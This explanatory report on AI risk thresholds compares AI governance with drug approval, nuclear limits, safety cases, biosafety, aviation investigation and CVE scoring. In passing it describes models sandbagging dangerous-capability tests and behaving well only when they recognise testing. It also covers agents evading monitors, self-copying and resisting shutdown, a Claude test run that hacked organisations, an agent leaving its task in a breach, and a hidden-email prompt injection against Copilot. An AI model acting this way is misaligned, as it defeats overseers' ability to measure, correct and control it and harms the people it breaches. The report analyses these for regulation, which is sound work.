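Developers could also argue that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. The argument is convincing for risk analysis, where even the best practices combined would score only 28%. But the field's youth does not explain why most companies lack an executive risk officer. It also does not fully excuse vague tolerances, because under ISO 14971 a pump maker is expected to set a limit before it knows exactly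 how often nurses will mistype a dose.

However, companies have a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague. California's 2025 Act requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them for breaking it. A company that promises to pause development when a test score reaches 60% clearly breaks its framework if it carries on, but it could hardly break one that says only that it "may consider" a pause, a phrase that Stelling and colleagues found in many frameworks. Unless regulators also require a minimum level of detail, the fines will tend to favor companies that promise less.

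## Acceptable risk and proof of safety before release

A company that promises only to keep risk "acceptable" in its safety framework decides both what is acceptable and whether its model qualifies. Drug companies must instead satisfy a regulator before they can sell a medicine, using trials whose size limits what anyone can conclude from them. AI developers can run far more tests than a drug trial has patients, but finding no problems in those tests is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in a trial.

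### How a regulator approves a medicine

Suppose a company wants to sell a new arthritis drug in the United States. It first tests the drug on cells and animals and sends the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to block the first trial on people. The trials usually grow from one phase to the next:

| Phase | Usual number of people | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? |
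| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? |
| 3 | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing treatment, and what are the side effects? |
| 4, after approval | Several thousand or more | Does it have rare or long-term side effects? |

Under American law, the burden of proof is on the drug company. The FDA must refuse a drug if the company's tests do not show that it is safe, or if there is no "substantial evidence" that it works. If the trials were too small or badly run, the company has to pay for better ones or give up on approval.

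In practice, a drug is safe enough if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it, and there is no single numerical threshold for this. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells in just under 1% of patients. The FDA approved it in 1989 for severely ill people whom other drugs had not helped, and required regular blood tests. The FDA would not approve a headache tablet with the same risk.

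### The rule of three

Suppose 3,000 patients take the arthritis drug in trials and none has liver failure. The true rate may still be above zero. If each patient has a probability *p* of liver failure, the chance that all *n* patients escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 3,000 patients, *p* is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher than that, more than 95% of such trials would produce at least one case, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But if a million people later take the drug, up to 1,000 of them could have liver failure, which would still be consistent with the trial's result.

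Regulators sometimes need much larger trials to detect rare side effects. In 1998 the FDA approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants in the trials had developed a bowel blockage, too few to rule out coincidence. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine the next year, and researchers later estimated that it caused roughly one blockage per 10,000 infants. The makers of two replacement vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants to check for this side effect.

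### Ten thousand AI test runs without a failure

Suppose a developer gives an agent 10,000 test tasks and it never breaks into anyone else's computers. By the same rule, the true rate is below about 1 in 3,300, with 95% confidence. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, it could still break in about 300 times a day.

A real case suggests how easily 10,000 runs can miss a problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If each break-in took one run, the rate was 1 in 47,000, and a random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have had about an 81% chance of containing no break-ins. The rule of three would still have held, because 1 in 47,000 is well below its limit of 1 in 3,300, but a team that saw no failures would have been wrong to conclude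 that there was no risk.

The rule also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble later use. If the 10,000 runs are 100 different tasks repeated 100 times each, the developer has learned a lot about those tasks but much less about others. Counting each task as one observation, the developer can conclude only that the agent fails on fewer than about 3% of kinds of task.

Users who search for weaknesses cause a more serious problem, which drug trials don't have because patients don't look for ways to make a drug harm them. If an unusual phrase made a chatbot give instructions for a weapon, and ordinary users typed it once in 100,000 requests, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen requests would have about a 90% chance of missing it. But anyone who found the phrase, or read about it online, could use it to get the instructions every time.

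Developers can hire people to attack the model, which is more informative than sampling ordinary requests. If skilled attackers spend 1,000 hours without success, that is good evidence that the safeguards are hard to break. But it does not show that the chance of success is below 3 in 1,000 per hour, because the next attacker may know a trick that none of the first group tried.

The calculation also fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 95% of the test runs and always behaves well in them. Only the other 500 runs are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the limit rises from 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 170. If the model recognises every test, the runs provide no limit. The developer usually does not know which of these cases applies.

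Collman and colleagues point out that in mature industries, the thing being assessed cannot subvert the assessment. They warn that a very capable model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. They conclude that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a dangerous task may still be able to do it.

### Developers as judges of their own models

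AI developers largely decide for themselves whether their safety testing is good enough, which drug companies are not allowed to do with their trials. British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block any that pose an unacceptable risk, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a summary of a parliamentary report from September 2026. The European Commission has stronger powers, but it does not approve models before release either.

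Sometimes a company's own standard does stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, later told MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", as LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports. (Alignment is the work of making a model act as people intend.)

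Duff Gordon offered the decision as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously. It is some evidence, since the company gave up a product it had planned to sell. But another company could not apply "enough" to its own model. If GPT-6.1 Astra refused, say, 98% of improper requests, OpenAI could shelve it while a competitor released a model that refused the same share. Both companies could truthfully say they do not release models they consider unsafe.

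Collman and colleagues noted that by March 2025 Anthropic had deleted a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported at the time that the company would now stop only if it had a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it, and the public may be no safer. But the change makes the rule depend partly on what competitors are doing, which does not affect how dangerous the company's own model is. A drug company cannot sell a risky medicine on the grounds that its rival is about to sell a worse one.

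Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei said it would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

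Amodei wrote of "costly delays", though Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. He also called for rules to stop companies from training or releasing models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such rules would restore something like the abandoned pledge and apply it to every company. Until they exist, Anthropic can end its pause whenever it chooses.

### The House of Commons report

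*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". Others include a lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, of evidence of safety before release, and of any power to stop a release.

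The committee had questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees in October, followed by representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The companies said they would not release unsafe models. But according to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law, the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

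The MPs recommend dividing the work between three bodies:

- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept.
- The AI Security Institute would give them technical evidence.
- A new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the limits. It could require independent checks, pause high-risk training, and delay or ban a release.

Under these proposals, developers of high-risk systems would also have to support their safety claims with evidence. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Reassessment matters more for AI than for medicines because a drug remains the same chemical after approval, whereas a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools within weeks.

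The committee also notes that the institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. If the institute had considered GPT-6.1 Astra too dangerous and OpenAI had disagreed, OpenAI's view would have prevailed.

The report does not bind the government, and its plan has weaknesses. Most developers of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the MPs acknowledge. A British regulator could keep a model out of the British market but could hardly stop a company from training it in California. Ministers also have a stake in the decision, because they want economic growth. But they have to explain their decision in public and can lose their jobs if voters dislike it. That is a good reason to give them the choice even if developers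 understand the technology better.

### How governments set limits in other industries

The committee's division of labour is common in other industries. Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the International Center for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. They find that in all four industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, and companies must show that their products or facilities meet the requirements. Government and outside inspectors then check.

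Nuclear regulators in the United States, France and Britain limit accident risk in different ways. American operators must show that each reactor's chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 a year. With about 95 reactors, this permits roughly one such accident a century. The limit for a large release of radioactivity is 1 in 1,000,000 a year. France allows a tenth of the American risk of core damage. Britain relies less on numbers and requires operators to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

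Each national government can therefore set its own limit without first agreeing on one with other governments. Within a country, however, all nuclear operators must follow the same rules. American AI companies have no common limit.

Behrens and Özcan describe AI companies as watching for a loosely defined condition that may lead to a loosely defined response. Their account predates the EU's enforcement powers, but its main point still holds because companies continue to choose their own limits. It is harder to say whether a government could write a better limit for a frontier model. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model.

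### Risk tiers based on expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting models by how much harm they are likely to cause instead of by what they can do. The paper followed a meeting that Oxford University's AI governance researchers held with experts from government, industry and civil society. Each tier is a category of expected harm, with safeguards chosen in advance. Under the proposal, a developer should not release a model if no safeguard can bring it down to an acceptable tier.

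Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by impact, like exposure in a risk register. The four tier names below follow an example in *Risk Tiers*, while the amounts and responses are invented:

| Tier | Expected harm per year | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Under $1 million | Release with ordinary monitoring |
| Risky | $1 million to $100 million | Add filters and identity checks |
| Dangerous | $100 million to $1 billion | Allow only approved users |
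| Unacceptable | Over $1 billion | Do not release |

Suppose one model creates a 10% chance each year of a cyberattack that costs $50 million, and a second creates a 0.1% chance of one that costs $50 billion. Their expected harms are $5 million and $50 million a year, which puts both in the "risky" tier. A government might reasonably worry more about the second model, because a country can recover more easily from a $50 million loss than from a $50 billion one. Caputo and colleagues allow for this by considering likelihood and severity separately. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while even an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable.

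Uncertainty is harder to deal with. If experts think the second model's 0.1% could really be anything from 0.001% to 10%, its expected harm could be anywhere from $500,000 to $5 billion, and it could belong in any of the four tiers. Caputo and colleagues accept that some estimates will have unacceptably large margins of error, and propose a different method for each situation:

1. Where risk managers can make usable estimates, they should use numbers. Cybersecurity is the best candidate, because organisations already report attacks and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones.
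2. Where they cannot, they should describe scenarios. The top tier would be a complete disaster of a particular kind, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it.
3. Where even scenarios do not work, they should use capability thresholds, as most companies do now.

Developers would assess a model repeatedly, starting before training with a forecast of its abilities. That is closer to the FDA's check before the first human trial than to a single decision at release.

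Common tiers would also let a government add up the risks from different companies. If six developers each accept a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the public faces a yearly chance of nearly 6%. Each company could be within its own limit while the total far exceeded what any government would accept. Caputo and colleagues also want regulators to consider benefits, as the FDA does, but they find that nobody can yet measure the benefits of an AI release well enough to compare them with the risks.

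### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear operators submit safety cases to their regulator. The operator sets out every hazard it can identify and explains why it cannot reasonably reduce the remaining risk further. It must also update the case when it makes a significant change.

For an AI agent, the main claim might be that the agent will not break into outside computers during testing. The developer could support it with two further claims:

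| Claim | Evidence | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A network filter stops attempts to leave the test environment | Engineers tried to get past it | 1 in 1,000 attempts |
| If an attempt gets past the filter, a monitor detects it in time to stop the agent | Staff staged escapes and counted how many the monitor missed | 1 in 100 escapes |

If the two failures are independent, only 1 in 100,000 attempts leads to a break-in. But an agent capable enough to get past the filter may also be able to hide from the monitor. In the worst case, the monitor misses every attempt that passes the filter, and the rate rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000. A reviewer has to read the safety case, not just the final figure, to see that the argument depends on independence and ask for evidence of it.

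Some companies have adopted parts of the method. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required a company governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that had reached one of the framework's danger levels. Anthropic's March 2025 policy required a positive argument that a model was far enough below a threshold. In both cases, however, the company that wanted to release the model also judged the argument, whereas a British nuclear operator has to persuade an outside regulator.

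A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe. AI developers could easily make the same mistake with a model that has behaved well in 10,000 tests. An outside reviewer whose job is to find faults in the argument would help, but only if the reviewer had enough access to test the claims.

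### Whether numerical limits are too precise

Numerical limits, like the likelihoods in a risk register, can be criticized for making guesses look scientific. A company could choose assumptions that put its estimate just below the limit. The rule of three is easy to misuse in this way because it produces a definite number whether or not its assumptions hold.

Collman and colleagues reply that developers should put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and update it as they learn more. The number is useful even if critics say it is wrong, because it gives them something specific to argue about. Collman and colleagues point out that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the levels of risk at which it would stop.

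NASA's history supports both sides of the argument over putting numbers on risk. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, some managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. The managers' figure was unjustifiably precise, but the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, could show what was wrong with it. It implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He could not have tested a statement that the risk was "acceptable" in the same way. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

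A regulator can also avoid false precision by asking for a range and applying the limit to its upper end. In the earlier example, the second model's expected harm was between $500,000 and $5 billion. The developer could release the model with filters if the regulator used the central estimate of $50 million, but would have to withhold it under the upper estimate until better evidence narrowed the range. Drug companies already work under a similar rule. A small trial with no deaths leaves a wide margin of error, so the company has to recruit more patients to reduce it.

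This works less well when no safe experiment could narrow the range. For example, a developer cannot release a model repeatedly to measure how often it causes a pandemic. A strict limit on the upper end of the range might then block every highly capable model, including ones with large benefits. Collman and colleagues would probably accept that result, because they believe an honest estimate would show continued development to be reckless. Most developers would not, so the dispute is partly about whether to build the models at all, as well as about statistics.

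Scenario-based tiers avoid some of this dispute. A government that cannot settle on a probability could still forbid the release of any agent that, in a realistic test, copies itself to an outside server and resists shutdown.

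## Whether medicine and biology are the right models for AI

People who want to regulate AI like medicines or dangerous microbes are making an argument from analogy:

1. Medicine and biology became safer through shared standards.
2. Frontier AI resembles them in the respects that made those standards work.
3. Frontier AI should therefore adopt similar instruments.

Safety standards and risk reporting in medicine and biology are much more settled in some areas than in others. Regulators never hear about most side effects, biologists still dispute which experiments are too dangerous, and most countries do not require laboratories to report accidents. Whether these fields are good models for AI depends on which of their practices is being copied. AI's differences from drugs and microbes matter a great deal for approving a product but very little for classifying an incident report.

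### Side effects that nobody reports

In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in each study had counted side effects by close monitoring, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not reached it. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

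Some of the missing reports would have added little because they concern mild reactions that regulators already know about. But according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels off in sheets. The current rate of under-reporting is uncertain, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* treats its true extent as unknown and still cites an estimate from 2006.

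A legal duty to report drug reactions has not ended underreporting. Swiss doctors and pharmacists must report serious or previously unknown reactions, but Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler (2026), in *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists*, cite a study that found a reporting rate of only 5% for hospital admissions linked to drug reactions. They surveyed 1,108 Swiss doctors and pharmacists to find out why. About 90% rejected the idea that reporting is pointless, but 43% found it time-consuming, 24% had legal concerns and 55% wanted clearer guidance on what to report. About two-thirds would spend no more than ten minutes on a report. The respondents were volunteers, who probably care more about reporting than their colleagues do.

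Under-reporting distorts estimates of how common a reaction is more than it hinders the search for new reactions. In the earlier example, 40 reports of liver failure among 200,000 people taking an arthritis drug meant at least one case per 5,000 patients. If 85% of cases went unreported, the 40 reports would represent about 267 cases, or one per 750 patients. The search still works if doctors under-report all reactions about equally, because every count shrinks in the same proportion.

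Companies can also mislead regulators. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of the drug reactions they reported. An AI regulator would be easier to mislead, because the developer may have the only records of what its agent did, whereas a drug regulator also hears from doctors and patients.

### The dispute over gain-of-function research

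Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily. Scientists do it partly to learn which natural mutations to watch for, but an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. The US government has repeatedly tried to define which experiments are too dangerous to fund.

In biology, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. It defines this as research that could seriously harm society and that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes. These include making a microbe more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an eradicated one. Research that "could potentially" lead to the same outcomes can go ahead if an independent body decides that it is not "dangerous" by this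 definition.

Suppose a team wants to grow a flu virus in the presence of an antiviral drug to see whether it becomes resistant. If the risk of resistance is "substantial" and the result could seriously harm society, the government cannot fund the work. If resistance is only a possibility, the team can apply for review. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about which description fits, and running the experiment might be the best way to find out.

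Scientists who support tighter rules have also complained about the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would hold back work on infectious diseases (ASM, 2026). The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that experts had made similar complaints about the May 2025 executive order that led to the policy.

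The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who favours the limits, points out that most of the seven categories already appeared in a 2004 American report, which he calls "excellent yet neglected" in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). Biologists have therefore had a fairly stable list of worrying outcomes for 22 years without agreeing on which experiments to forbid. Frontier AI is in much the same position, with short lists of dangers that largely match but no common limits.

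The policy also applies mainly to institutions that receive federal money. Others are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and a full ban would need a new law. Governments have less funding leverage over frontier developers, which pay for most of their research with private investment and sales.

### Accidents in laboratories

No worldwide rule requires laboratories to report accidents. The International Health Regulations cover outbreaks, so a government must notify WHO of a SARS case that began in a laboratory, but a spill that infects nobody would usually go unreported. Canada, Britain and several EU countries have formal reporting systems, and the United States has one for select agents, according to *The Biosafety Research Road Map*. Most other countries do not legally require reporting.

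Even the American rules have gaps. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires the institutions it funds to report significant accidents within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. But these rules cover research with genetically engineered material, so they may not apply to an infection from an unmodified microbe. A draft policy from NIH (2026) would extend them to natural microbes that cause disease in people, but still only at institutions that NIH supports.

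*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody keeps a complete international register of level 3 and level 4 laboratories. Estimates of the number of level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous microbes, include 43, 69 and 110, though one of these counts includes laboratories under construction. One study found 309 laboratory incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2021, though the true number is probably higher. It attributed about 69% of the incidents it found to procedural errors. In Lanzhou, China, officials recorded 10,528 infections after expired disinfectant let *Brucella* bacteria escape into the air in 2019.

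Drug trials have kept dangerous medicines off the market, and biosafety rules have probably prevented many infections, though nobody can count them. Standards are more effective when they let someone withhold permission, as the FDA can when a trial is too small, than when they depend on busy people volunteering information afterwards. If AI companies and governments copied only the voluntary reporting, they could expect incidents to go unreported, as they do in medicine and biology.

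### How AI differs from microbes and medicines

*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, an essay on an online forum, argues against using biological risk as a model for AI risk. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change slowly and have evolved defences. AI can also act on computers, infrastructure, financial systems and politics, few of which have robust defences. Biologists can therefore study a limited number of ways a microbe can cause harm, while the ways AI could cause harm have no comparable limit.

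The essay adds that researchers who handle pathogens have a personal reason to follow safety rules, because an accident could infect them. An engineer whose AI agent hacks into a hospital on another continent is in no physical danger, so AI companies need other incentives, such as fines or liability.

Some of the other differences are weaker objections to using medicine and biology as models for AI. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, describes AI as having no clear reporting rules and nobody to receive reports, but Europe and California have since provided both. Even where AI lacks standards, that doesn't show it shouldn't adopt them. The essay also estimates that drug companies spend 50% to 90% of their development costs on quality and safety, and AI companies only a few per cent. These estimates are rough, and even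 exact figures would reflect a choice by AI companies rather than a fact about the technology.

In comments challenging the biorisk essay, one reader pointed out that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems. Another objected that immunology is far from well understood, and that only experiments can show whether a new vaccine will cause an autoimmune reaction. The author replied that biologists at least have accepted methods for finding out, even if they are expensive, whereas nobody can fully verify an AI model's safety before release.

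A third commenter objected to weighing all the similarities against all the differences, because whether one thing is a good guide to another depends on the question. Two people's hearts may work in nearly the same way, for example, while their tastes in film are very different. The author accepted that a title such as "Biorisk is Often an Unhelpful Analogy" would be better, but maintained that many people use the comparison carelessly. He was content for people to cite COVID-19 as a reason to act early against a fast-growing danger, but objected to the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. In practice, both positions support judging each borrowed instrument separately.

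The most important difference between AI and drugs that need approval is how quickly AI changes. A phase 3 trial takes almost four years on average, according to the physician's essay, and a company that alters its drug needs new studies. AI developers replace their leading models every few months. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) recommends clinical research and aviation as examples, but concedes that AI's capabilities change so fast that checks before release are "a moving target". It adds that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about the outcome of a clinical trial.

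Drugs are also approved for specific uses. Doctors may prescribe a drug for other conditions, but the company can market it only for the approved ones. The physician's essay suggests narrowing the permitted uses of AI in the same way. This could work for an agent that schedules hospital appointments and has no access to the open internet, but it would remove much of the value of a general chatbot, which people buy because it can do many things. Drug trials also weren't designed to find out whether a customer could use the product to harm other people, which is one of the main concerns about frontier AI.

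Models may also detect that they are being tested, which no drug can do. Drug researchers face a related problem, because patients who know they are getting the real drug may report feeling better. Researchers therefore hide who has the drug and who has the placebo. AI testers can similarly disguise tests as ordinary work, for example by building them from real users' requests. But a placebo only has to be convincing to people, while a disguise that works on this year's model may not work on the next one.

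### Where AI has an advantage

Few companies build frontier models, so a regulator would have fewer organisations to oversee than in biology. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and a regulator could meet the safety staff of all twelve in a month. Garbuglia and colleagues, by comparison, cite a count of 3,515 biosafety level 3 laboratories in 149 countries. Having few developers helps less when a model's weights are published, because thousands of other organisations can then run and modify it.

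Developers can also record everything an agent does on their own servers, including each command and its time. By contrast, a patient who feels ill at home may never tell a doctor, and the doctor may not suspect the drug. *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* describes how Swiss researchers tried to make up for missing reports by searching hospitals' diagnosis codes for likely drug reactions. AI companies could search far more detailed records for incidents, but they would still have to do the searching, as OpenAI's delay in finding the Medicare breach showed.

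Tests on AI are easier to repeat as well. A developer can start a thousand copies of a model from the same point, change one safeguard and run them again, but nobody can return a patient to the state they were in before taking a drug. Testing with human attackers can also be large-scale. The physician's essay gives the example of Gandalf, an online game with more than a million sessions in which people try to get past a chatbot's defences.

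Serious attackers are much more expensive to imitate. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 teams with $1 million each could get dangerous help from a model. By the rule of three, about 3,000 such teams would have to try and fail, at a cost of $3 billion. The physician estimates this is about a hundred times the cost of a comparable drug trial, and a new model might require another round of testing.

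### Aviation and software security

Other industries offer tools that medicine and biology lack. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that a UN panel on AI drew on aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, concludes that no earlier technology provides a complete template.

Aviation's main contribution would be accident investigation. Under international rules, the country where a crash happens normally investigates it, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can take part. The purpose is to prevent another crash rather than assign blame. In the United States, the investigators work for a board separate from the aviation regulator, so they can criticise the regulator too. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier to be frank about causes.

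If AI had the same arrangement, Australia would have led an investigation into the Medicare breach, with American investigators taking part. They could have examined OpenAI's logs to find out why the agent left its task and why nobody noticed for weeks. *Beyond Training* cites a proposal to add independent investigators to the EU's reporting system for AI and to separate reporting from liability. Victims would still need another way to prove their case, because a system that completely protects companies that report candidly would leave the Australian government to pay its own costs from the breach.

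Aviation's rules have failed too. In 1977 a captain at Tenerife began his take-off without clearance and hit another aircraft, killing 583 people. *Who Can Say No?* uses the crash to show that a safety check can fail when a captain doesn't listen to his co-pilot. Airlines later trained crews to challenge their captains. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) says regulation contributed to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in aviation safety. But engines, radar and weather forecasts also improved over the same period, so the figure does not show how much of the improvement came from regulation.

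Aircraft certification would be harder to copy for AI than accident investigation. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that certification methods fail for AI systems but could still improve the documents that govern those systems. A company that promised "adequate safeguards" would then have to link that promise to specific evidence and state which model and conditions the promise covers.

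Software security has a shared system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), that gives each publicly disclosed flaw one number, so different organizations can tell when they have the same problem. A companion system, CVSS, scores severity from 0 to 10. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, is CVE-2014-0160. Under CVSS version 3.1, it gets 3.9 points for ease of attack, because anyone on the internet could exploit it without a password, and 3.6 for damage, because attackers could read private data but not alter it or shut the system down. The total, rounded up, is 7.5. If attackers could also have altered data and shut the system down, the score would have been 9.8.

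Some flaws in AI products already have CVE numbers, such as CVE-2025-32711, which let hidden instructions in an email extract private data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The system suits such cases because Microsoft could identify the faulty product and fix it, but it suits a model's own behaviour less well. Suppose an unusual phrase makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions three times in ten, and slightly different phrases work twice in ten. It is unclear whether these are one flaw or several, and retraining the model to resist them may create others. A CVSS base score also measures a flaw's severity, not how likely anyone is to exploit it.

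Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before publishing it, so the maker has time to fix it. *The Watchtower Imperative* presents Anthropic's Project Glasswing as evidence that this kind of coordinated disclosure and continuous outside testing are feasible for frontier AI. But the project involves only a few security organisations, and no experts on medicine or child development.

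The three fields' methods would serve different purposes after the same incident. If an agent used a flaw in a file-sharing program to enter a hospital's server, a CVE number would help other hospitals find and fix the flaw. An aviation-style investigation would establish why the agent entered the server. Drug-style monitoring would show whether one developer's agents did this unusually often. Of the three, monitoring would also work best for slow harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which involve no single incident to investigate or flaw to catalogue.

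### Which instruments carry over

| Instrument | Does it fit? | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Coded terms for side effects | Yes | Terms for events such as unauthorised access, with deaths and costs recorded separately |
| Early reports, with details later | Yes | A trigger that includes break-ins and near misses without injuries |
| "Missing information" in a drug's risk plan | Yes | A named person responsible for filling each gap |
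| Reports from doctors and patients | With changes | Routine searches of logs, as well as reports from users and victims |
| Lists of dangerous microbes | With changes | Duties that begin when a developer cannot rule out a listed ability |
| Biosafety levels | With changes | Safeguards based on the model, its tools and its users together |
| Trials and approval | With changes | Tests by skilled attackers, and a new assessment after each major change |
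| Approval for one stated use | Only for specialised products | Technical limits on what the product can do |
| Recall of a product | Not for published weights | A stricter decision before publication |

The tools that carry over most easily from medicine and biology to AI are those that deal with information, such as incident reports. A regulator can classify an AI incident without knowing why the model caused it, just as a drug regulator can classify a patient's nausea without knowing its cause. Most of the objections in the biorisk essay also don't apply to these tools, because a report can describe harm to a power grid as easily as harm to a person.

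Trials and approval would need the most adaptation for AI. A regulator could approve a model together with its safeguards, tools and permitted users, then reassess it after each material change, as British MPs have proposed. The regulator would never keep up if it treated every small update as a new product, but if it ignored small updates, a developer could get a weak model approved and gradually make it dangerous. Regulators would therefore need to define a material change, which the gain-of-function dispute suggests would be difficult.

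A developer can recall an AI model only while it controls the model. A drug company can ask pharmacies to return its tablets, and an AI company can switch off a model on its own servers. But the AI company cannot recall weights it has published, so a regulator would have to act before publication.

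## How long agreement on safety standards has taken

Safety rules in medicine and biology have taken from eight months to more than a decade to agree. The fastest followed heavily reported disasters, when American legislators already had a bill they could use. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have produced voluntary texts about as quickly as biologists did in the 1970s. Formal AI standards are taking longer, and developers replace their models several times while a committee is writing one.

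### From first alarm to binding rule

| Agreement | First alarm, or start of talks | Agreed text | Binding rule | Time to text | Time to binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law on drug safety | October 1937, sulfanilamide deaths | June 1938 | June 1938 | 8 months | 8 months |
| US law on drug effectiveness | November 1961, thalidomide | October 1962 | October 1962 | 11 months | 11 months |
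| WHO drug monitoring | November 1961, thalidomide | 1968 | None; countries choose to join | 6 to 7 years | – |
| NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA | July 1973, scientists' warning | June 1976 | June 1976, for NIH-funded work | 2 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months |
| US biosafety manual | 1969, first hazard classification | March 1984 | None; the manual is advisory | About 15 years | – |
| International Health Regulations | March 2003, SARS alert | May 2005 | June 2007 | 2 years 2 months | 4 years 3 months |
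| Good Clinical Practice | April 1990, talks begin | May 1996 | April 1997, in Japan | 6 years 1 month | 7 years |
| MedDRA | April 1990, talks begin | March 1999, first release | 2003, for urgent reports in Europe | 8 years 11 months | About 13 years |
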